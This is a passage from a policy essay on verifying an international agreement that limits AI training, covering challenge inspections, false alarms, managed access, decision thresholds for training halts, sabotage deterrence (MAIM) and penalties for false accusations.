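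False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose the network checks 1,000 data centres every week and wrongly flags a compliant one 0.1% of the time. It would order about 52 needless visits a year. If the United States and China each hosted half the data centres, each would receive about 26 visits, more than the 20 challenge inspections that either version of the draft allows. The operators would have to make the trigger less sensitive, and would then miss more violations. A hostile government might also set off an alarm on purpose, for example by renting chips in a rival's data centre through a front company and running something suspicious on them.

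The network would also detect little about an undeclared building except its electricity use. Automatic visits would suit declared data centres, but A would still need a right to challenge B over the undeclared one.

### The first 24 hours

The chemical treaty gives the host a lot of time. The host learns the site's location at least 12 hours before the inspectors land. It can spend three days or more arguing over the site's boundary, and may keep the team out for up to 108 hours after its arrival. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, so it could end as late as eight days after the team landed.

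A 24-hour deadline is much better, but only if inspectors can reach the site that quickly. In the workshop's fictional case, 30 inspectors needed seats on commercial flights that were nearly full, and each airline could take only ten of them a day. The OPCW had no aircraft and had found charter flights too expensive. Visas can also take too long, as the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* would give a country 48 hours to issue them. An AI agreement with a 24-hour rule would need visas issued in advance, aircraft kept available and teams stationed in the countries with the most chips. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests putting declared chips within 12 hours of an international airport, but that wouldn't help inspectors reach a secret building.

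B could not easily remove thousands of chips and their cooling and power equipment in 24 hours. Under both versions of the draft, foreign officials could also search people and vehicles leaving the site, whereas the chemical treaty exempts people on foot and private cars. But B could delete the model or send a copy elsewhere over the network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that joint monitoring of a data centre's network traffic would reduce the risk of someone moving a model improperly. Neither version's rules for challenge inspections mention such monitoring. The inspection is therefore likely to show whether B hid a large computing cluster, but much less likely to find the model.

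The inspectors would also arrive too late to prevent most violations. A cluster of 1,000 chips would take almost twelve days to reach 10^24 operations, so inspectors might arrive while it was still running if A noticed it at once. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need under three hours. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a system that finds a forbidden model only after somebody has trained and copied it provides information but no warning. He recommends continuous reporting during training as well as a rapid challenge process.

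Speed matters less for testing an accusation than for stopping a violation. If the accused state has preserved its records, a finding two weeks after the accusation can still help a government decide whether to support sanctions.

### What the host may hide

Managed access lets a host protect secrets unrelated to the accusation. Under the chemical treaty, B could remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, limit what the inspectors' instruments show and let inspectors enter only a random selection of rooms. If B gave less than full access, it would have to make every reasonable effort to answer the concern another way.

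The same list lets the host log off its computers. This protects business secrets at a chemical plant and still lets inspectors examine the tanks and pipes, but at an AI site it would hide most of the evidence. An AI agreement would therefore need its own list. B might be allowed to cover screens that show customers' names or military projects, but it would have to show inspectors the chip counts, wiring, power records and logs of what the chips had been doing.

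Random selection needs the same care. In the workshop's case, inspectors entered five of a laboratory's 15 rooms. If only one room had held forbidden work, they would have had a one in three chance of choosing it. Several participants said that the team should have looked through every open door before choosing. Random selection suits rows of identical equipment much better. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes it for data centres, where inspectors would examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. If 50 of 1,000 racks were altered, inspectors who opened 60 would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one, but if only one rack were altered, the chance would be 6%.

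The most serious objection to these inspections is the risk of espionage. During one British practice inspection, the person playing the accuser's observer arrived with a list of secrets to collect. The hosts confined the observer to a small room, and the observer called a press conference and accused them of concealment. A state making a false accusation could benefit either way, by learning something valuable or by complaining that it was refused access. The test ban treaty and the chemical weapons treaty both let the accuser send an observer, which makes the result more credible to the accuser but adds to this risk.

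Daley thinks AI makes the problem worse. A rival could combine seemingly harmless records of when a laboratory's chips were busy with satellite images, hiring data and publications to work out when the next model is due. It could also store the records and analyse them years later with better AI. A host that fears this will release less information, which will leave more doubt about its compliance and lead its opponents to demand more access.

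Daley proposes what he calls filterability. The inspectors' equipment should separate the answer to the treaty question from all other information, and the host should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Recent research has measured and reduced leaks of that other information in six limited tasks. Daley says nobody has shown that filterability could work across a whole agreement against a hostile state.

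An AI test that reported only whether the trigger was crossed would leave an innocent B unable to challenge a wrong answer. The chemical analyser that OPCW inspectors carry has a similar defect. Its software hides part of the result to protect the host's secrets, and at the strictest setting it reports only "yes" or "no" to the presence of a banned chemical. The chemist can't tell whether the match was exact, or even whether the machine was working. Tucker's report suggests running the full analysis in front of the host instead. For AI this would mean testing the model in B's building, with B's engineers present, and leaving the detailed results there under a joint seal so that both sides could open them if B disputed the answer.

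British officials who ran practice inspections at their own government's sites concluded that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access. This finding is encouraging, although no hostile power took part. They also learned that when a host was too helpful, inspectors suspected it of steering them.

### Reaching a finding

Both sides first have to accept the inspectors. The chemical treaty keeps nationals of the accuser and the accused off the team. Both versions of the AI draft instead require the two states to approve the team. This would make it harder for either side to dismiss the result, but the accused state could delay a visit by rejecting names. To prevent that, the draft would have the technical body keep lists of approved inspectors, which would work only if states could not later withdraw their approval.

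There may not be enough suitable inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At company rates, a team of 30 would cost $15 million to $90 million a year, which the governments of two great powers could easily afford. Finding independent people would be harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. Many of the best engineers work for companies in the accusing or the accused country, or hope to return to one. The OPCW, for comparison, recruited no experts in forensic computing in 2002, and on a practice inspection in Brazil some of its inspectors understood only about three quarters of what they heard.

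Governments' AI institutes already test models, so they could lend some of the staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that the network of these institutes might eventually help to produce an international inspection agency. In B's case, three institutes could each test the same model in B's building. One could come from A's side, one from B's and one from a country both accept.

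The benefit of using three institutes depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a test like the one in the earlier example, which caught 80% of real crossings and wrongly flagged 10% of innocent models. If their errors are independent and at least two must report a crossing, the detection rate rises to about 90% and the false alarm rate falls to under 3%. The share of positive results that come from a real crossing would then rise from 39% to about 72%. If all three used the same flawed set of questions, they would make the same errors and the share would stay at 39%. The institutes should therefore agree on what the trigger means but design some of their tests separately. Beijing would also not regard two close allies as independent, however good their methods were.

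Even if B passes a good test, A can reply that B must have hidden its real model. Daley proposes testing such doubts before anyone makes an accusation. Under agreed conditions, a panel that both sides trust would try out ways of cheating, such as splitting a training run among several sites. It would disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it and publish how often the cheating succeeded, while keeping the details of the methods secret. If A then claimed that B had split its training run to avoid detection, other governments would know how hard that is.

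The nuclear test ban provides a precedent. International scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for its monitoring system, mostly before governments had agreed on a ban. AI changes too fast for that schedule, so Daley wants short rounds of tests that the scientists can revise. He accepts that politicians would still decide how much doubt to tolerate. In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year for a complete test ban and Washington asked for seven, and no measurement could have shown which number was right. Advance testing cannot remove that kind of dispute, but it would make it harder for an accuser to treat an untested theory of cheating as evidence.

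Under the chemical treaty, inspectors report facts and the Executive Council considers whether the accused state broke the rules. The AI draft also leaves that decision to its council. Because the council decides by consensus, China or the United States could accept a visit, receive a damaging report and then veto the conclusion. Excluding the accuser and the accused from the vote would remove this veto, but if they were the council's only members, nobody would be left to vote.

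### Publishing the result

Chemical inspectors would have 72 hours after a visit to write a preliminary report and 20 days to complete a draft of the final one. The accused government may comment on the draft, but the inspectors do not have to accept its changes. All treaty members then receive the final report, with confidential material in a separate annex. The report must describe how much access the accused gave, and both the accuser and the accused can add their own assessments. The treaty's council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection.

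The AI draft has weaker rules on this point. In both versions the inspectors pass relevant findings to the council, but the articles on inspections and disputes don't require the council to publish them. Under the consensus rule, an accuser could therefore block publication of a report that cleared its rival. An agreement designed to protect innocent states would let the accused state publish the unclassified findings itself, but only in full, so that it could not select the flattering parts.

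The wording of the inspectors' report would matter as much as the right to publish it. Finding no dangerous model in B's building would not show that B had none elsewhere or at another time, and Tucker's report advises accusers to explain beforehand that a failure to find proof does not establish full compliance. An accuser who had invented the charge could use the same point to avoid withdrawing it. The inspectors' report should therefore state what the visit did rule out, giving the number of chips counted, how many operations those chips could have performed since B installed them, and which of A's specific claims were wrong.

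For the model tests, the inspectors' report should give the number of attempts, the range of plausible results, the known error rates and weaker models' scores on the same tasks. It should list the rooms and records the inspectors did not see. It should also include any inspector's dissent and explain why the others disagreed, which the OPCW's report on Douma did not do.

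## What should happen before an accusation is proved, and after one is disproved?

Inspectors need days or weeks to test an accusation, and even a good inspection yields only a probability. In an example from Baker and colleagues, a verifier concludes that a state is 90% likely to be compliant. Other governments must then decide what to do about the remaining 10% chance of a violation, and they have even less evidence while the inspection is under way. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, stops at detecting a violation and does not specify how governments should respond.

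### Two ways to be wrong

Governments can err by halting an innocent state over a false accusation, or by ignoring a true one and letting a guilty state carry on. Let F be the harm from the first error, M the harm from the second, and p the probability that the accused state has crossed the trigger.

A halt is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. A halt is therefore worthwhile when

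p × M > (1 − p) × F

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing would do nine times as much harm as a wrongful halt, a halt is justified once the chance of a crossing exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. In the earlier invented example, a habitual accuser's claim raised that chance only to 7%, and a positive test then raised it to 39%. Other governments should therefore not impose a halt on the accusation alone, but they should after the positive test, even though 61% of such halts would fall on innocent states, an error rate no criminal court would accept. The rule compares harms and does not establish guilt, so a halt under it should not count as a finding that the accused broke the agreement.

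### Inflating the danger

An accuser can get a halt without new evidence by persuading others that M is larger. If they accept that a missed crossing is 19 times as bad as a wrongful halt, the probability of a crossing needed to justify a halt falls to 5%, and the habitual accuser's word is enough. At 99 times, the threshold is 1%, so a halt would be justified even after a negative test that left a 2% chance of a crossing.

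However, an accuser who sincerely believed in the 99 should want every leading laboratory to stop, including those at home. In the example, outsiders thought there was a 5% chance of a crossing before anyone made an accusation, which is already above the 1% bar. Scher and colleagues propose a halt for everyone, starting from the view, which they say many experts hold, that future AI has around a 10% chance of causing human extinction. A government that quoted the same 10% against a rival while its own companies kept training would be harder to believe.

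The accuser may gain from a wrongful halt of its rival. F, the harm from a wrongful halt, would then be negative for the accuser, and it would favour a halt however weak the evidence. The accused has the opposite incentive and will exaggerate F, perhaps by claiming that a halt would close its hospitals. Neither should decide how strong the evidence must be. The members could agree on a threshold when they sign, before they know who will accuse whom, though they would probably find the number hard to negotiate.

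### Steps that cost an innocent state little

The same rule applies to smaller measures. Suppose a year's halt would do 50 units of harm to an innocent state, and missing a real crossing would do 450. A two-week pause in one training run might do 2. If pausing while inspectors worked would avoid a tenth of the harm from a real crossing, or 45 units, the pause would be justified when the chance of a crossing was above 2/(2 + 45), about 4%. The halt would require a chance above 50/(50 + 450), or 10%. An accusation that leaves the chance at 7% would then justify the pause but not the halt.

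| Step | Cost to an innocent state | What a dishonest accuser gains | Useful limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | Storage and some staff time | A headline | Records stay sealed in the host's building until an inspection |
| Pause one training run for two weeks | Idle chips and a later release | A short delay, and confirmation that the run exists | The accuser pauses a run of similar size |
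| Add monitoring | Staff time and some risk to secrets | A longer look at the rival's work | A fixed end date and inspectors from third countries |

A two-week pause would cost a large developer about $30 million in idle chips, assuming a cluster of 100,000 H100s that last four years. At the 2025 price in the draft by Scher and colleagues, about $500,000 for sixteen chips, that cluster would cost about $3.1 billion. The loss might be smaller, because developers save copies of a model during training and could use the chips for other work during the pause. It could also be much larger if the delay let a competitor release its model first.

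An accuser could also request pauses repeatedly. The draft allows 20 challenge inspections a year, so if each brought a two-week pause, a country could lose 40 weeks. A second pause over the same building should therefore require new evidence. Making the accuser pause too would remove much of what it gains from the other country's pause, unless it had no large run under way.

The draft allows some interim measures, but they can last too long. Its technical body can pause a declared training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities, and the pause lasts until the body thinks it is safe to continue. In the *If Anyone Builds It* version, owners must switch off chips that inspectors cannot monitor well enough, even if no one suspects the owners of cheating. Both versions handle emergency changes to the compute thresholds better. The head of the technical body can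 make these changes immediately, but they lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. Measures against an accused state could lapse in the same way unless members other than the accuser and the accused voted to renew them.

### How long can governments wait?

The longer an agreement lasts, the less time it may leave for investigation. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two AI powers, one of which starts six months behind. Both stop advancing their AI, but their stocks of chips keep growing, so the follower catches up faster the later it secretly resumes work. In Gan's model, catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause and 5.74 months if it resumes two years later. A three-month investigation would use up a quarter of that time at the start and more than half after two years.

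Gan calculates that both countries would find the agreement worth keeping for 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, they would keep it for 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, they would have no reason to begin. These figures come from an illustrative scenario and assumed national interests, so the exact months mean little. The finding that the time available shrinks is more convincing, because it follows from the growth in chips. An agreement that also limited new chips would slow that shrinkage. Members could also speed up inspections as the pause went on, which would be fairer to the accused than accepting weaker evidence.

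In Gan's model, a country that discovers a secret advance responds by resuming its own development. Resuming development is much less dangerous than attacking, but it is also what a government looking for an excuse to leave the pause would want.

### Acting on one's own judgment

Scher and colleagues' draft lets a member use force without an inspection first. A member may take "protective actions", including sabotage by hacking, the seizure of chips and military strikes, if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, or is about to. The draft does not define credible evidence. Members must also assume that unauthorised AI development above the training limits aims at superintelligence, so an accuser would have to show only that the rival had broken a limit.

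Outside emergencies, a member should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish a statement giving the action's purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. But the statement need not contain evidence, and the member may delay it for security reasons. Other members must not retaliate against an action that meets the requirements, so an innocent victim would have to argue that the action did not meet them before retaliating.

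The council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that the action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can call for sanctions or make the offender give up chips. But under the consensus rule, the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The *If Anyone Builds It* version is better because a majority of its council can condemn an action. However, it makes leaving the treaty hard, because a state that withdraws must give a year's notice, must surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and can still face protective actions.

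Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can stop a state from using force that it thinks its security requires, but that written rules may at least prevent some misuse. They set short deadlines for answers and inspections, hoping that states will wait for a ruling. This is a good reason to have rules on force, but the rules could also require a state planning a strike to show its evidence in confidence to a few agreed third countries. That would expose its sources far less than publication would.

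One of the draft's own precedents, the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, illustrates the danger. The bombing aimed to weaken Iraq's ability to make banned weapons, but according to the Iraq Survey Group, Iraq had probably given up those weapons years earlier.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Other writers expect states to sabotage each other's AI projects without any treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because each could destroy the other in reply. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They might start with covert sabotage,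 then move to open cyberattacks, bombing and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

MAIM's supporters most want to deter AI research done entirely by AI, which is almost the same as the trigger at automated AI research. A government that expects to lose everything if a rival achieves this first sets M extremely high, so by the rule above it should attack on slight evidence. The outcome then depends on how well it can see what the rival is doing.

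In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states cannot see a rival's AI progress well enough for deterrence to work. He imagines American officials who notice China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had relied on better algorithms. A breakthrough might also come faster than spies could report it, and work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying to check on a rival can look the same as spying to steal from it. Arnold also fears that each side would strike first because it expected the other to.

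*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, argues that the plan's reasoning is circular. Supporters say a state could use the threat of sabotage to press for inspections. But the threat is believable only if the state can tell when its rival has crossed the line, and for that it needs the inspections. The essay also gives reasons to doubt that sabotage would work. In the exercises its author had seen, players acting as the United States and China often sabotaged each other, which slowed AI development but never stopped it. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, adds that states may struggle to tell who carried out an attack.

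Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect AI systems doing AI research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to respond. They also want states to discuss red lines and build up verification. They are probably right that some governments would consider sabotage even without MAIM, and agreed-upon warnings would be safer than none.

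Their answer does less to help a state that rivals wrongly suspect. Hendrycks and Khoja say the threat of sabotage works even if nobody can tell who carried it out, but an anonymous saboteur never has to justify the attack or admit a mistake. They also argue that if a state keeps protecting its AI projects against attack and rejects transparency despite early sabotage, its rivals will have "ample confirmation" of its "belligerent intentions". An innocent state that had just been attacked would also protect its laboratories and might well refuse to let the suspected attackers in. American officials had reasoned about Iraq's empty sites in much the same way as Hendrycks and Khoja.

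Making countries less vulnerable would also make mistaken attacks less likely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict over AI by making the AI industry and the systems around it more resilient. A country that expected to withstand a rival's breakthrough would assign M a lower value. If M fell from nine times F to three times F, the threshold for a halt would rise from 10% to 25%. Resilience would help less if the main danger were an AI system that nobody could control.

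### Who pays for a false alarm?

In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese merchant ship, the Yinhe, was carrying two chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. The US Navy shadowed the ship for more than a month, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Weapons Chemicals Found on Gulf Ship, China Says* (1993). A search then found neither chemical. China demanded a formal apology and $13 million in damages, but the State Department only called the affair "unfortunate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*. In *Spy vs Spy* (2018), an ADST oral history, an American diplomat recalls that Washington had a cargo list from customs officials in Singapore, and that the ship actually held toys and ballpoint pens. The accusation looks like an honest mistake, but it still delayed an innocent shipper.

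Existing treaties contain mild penalties for abusive inspection requests. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* requires states to refrain from unfounded requests. If the Executive Council finds that an accuser abused the right to request an inspection, it must examine whether the accuser should pay any of the cost. Article IX does not provide for charging a state whose honest request finds nothing. The test ban treaty, published by the Centre for International Law as *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), also forbids "unfounded or abusive" requests. Its council could charge an abusive accuser for the preparations and suspend its right to request inspections or to sit on the council. Neither council has had occasion to apply these penalties.

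Having to pay for an inspection would hardly deter a great power. Thirty international inspectors working for eight days would cost about $85,000 before travel and equipment, even if each earned $130,000 a year, the top of their pay range. The accuser might have delayed a project worth billions. Neither of the two AI drafts includes even this penalty. Their articles on inspections and disputes let members complain about the misuse of protective actions but do not require them to avoid unfounded inspection requests.

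### Punishing liars without silencing honest accusers

A heavier penalty for every accusation that inspectors fail to confirm would conflict with the decision rule. If a 10% chance of a crossing is enough to justify action, governments should report suspicions of 10%, and nine out of ten such reports will be wrong. Some unconfirmed accusations will also be true, because a test that catches 80% of real crossings misses one in five. A government could then be punished for a correct accusation.

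A penalty should depend on what the accuser did with its evidence. Forging a document or hiding a result that contradicted the charge would deserve punishment, while misreading a satellite photograph would not. Investigators could seldom prove forgery or concealment without seeing the accuser's files, so an agreement could make access to them a condition of any measure that hurts the accused, such as a training pause. An uncertain government could still raise its concern privately without opening its files or risking a penalty. An accuser caught lying could lose the right to trigger pauses for some years but keep the right to request inspections, because its next charge might be true.

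A fund paid for by members could compensate innocent states without anyone having to prove that the accuser lied. It could cover losses from an interim measure once inspectors had cleared the accused, up to a fixed limit to discourage developers from inflating their claims. Two weeks of idle chips in the example above would cost about $30 million, which the two largest AI powers could easily afford. The fund would make an honest mistake less damaging and give innocent states a reason to accept a pause, but it would do little to deter liars unless they had to repay it.

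Whistleblowers need more protection than governments do, because a person can lose a job, a country or a life. Scher and colleagues' draft protects people who "in good faith" provide "credible information" about violations. It bans retaliation against them and their families, cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and requires members to offer asylum. But if inspectors found nothing, an employer might claim the information was never credible and dismiss the employee. Whistleblowers would be safer if protection depended only on whether they believed what they reported.

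Generous protection could also attract people who invent stories. Curveball was seeking asylum in Germany when he made up his account of Iraq's mobile laboratories. Paying informants, which Scher and colleagues mention as an option, would add to the incentive to lie. Governments could offer asylum to anyone whose report puts them at risk, but treat the report as unconfirmed until someone has checked it against chip records, power use or another witness's account.
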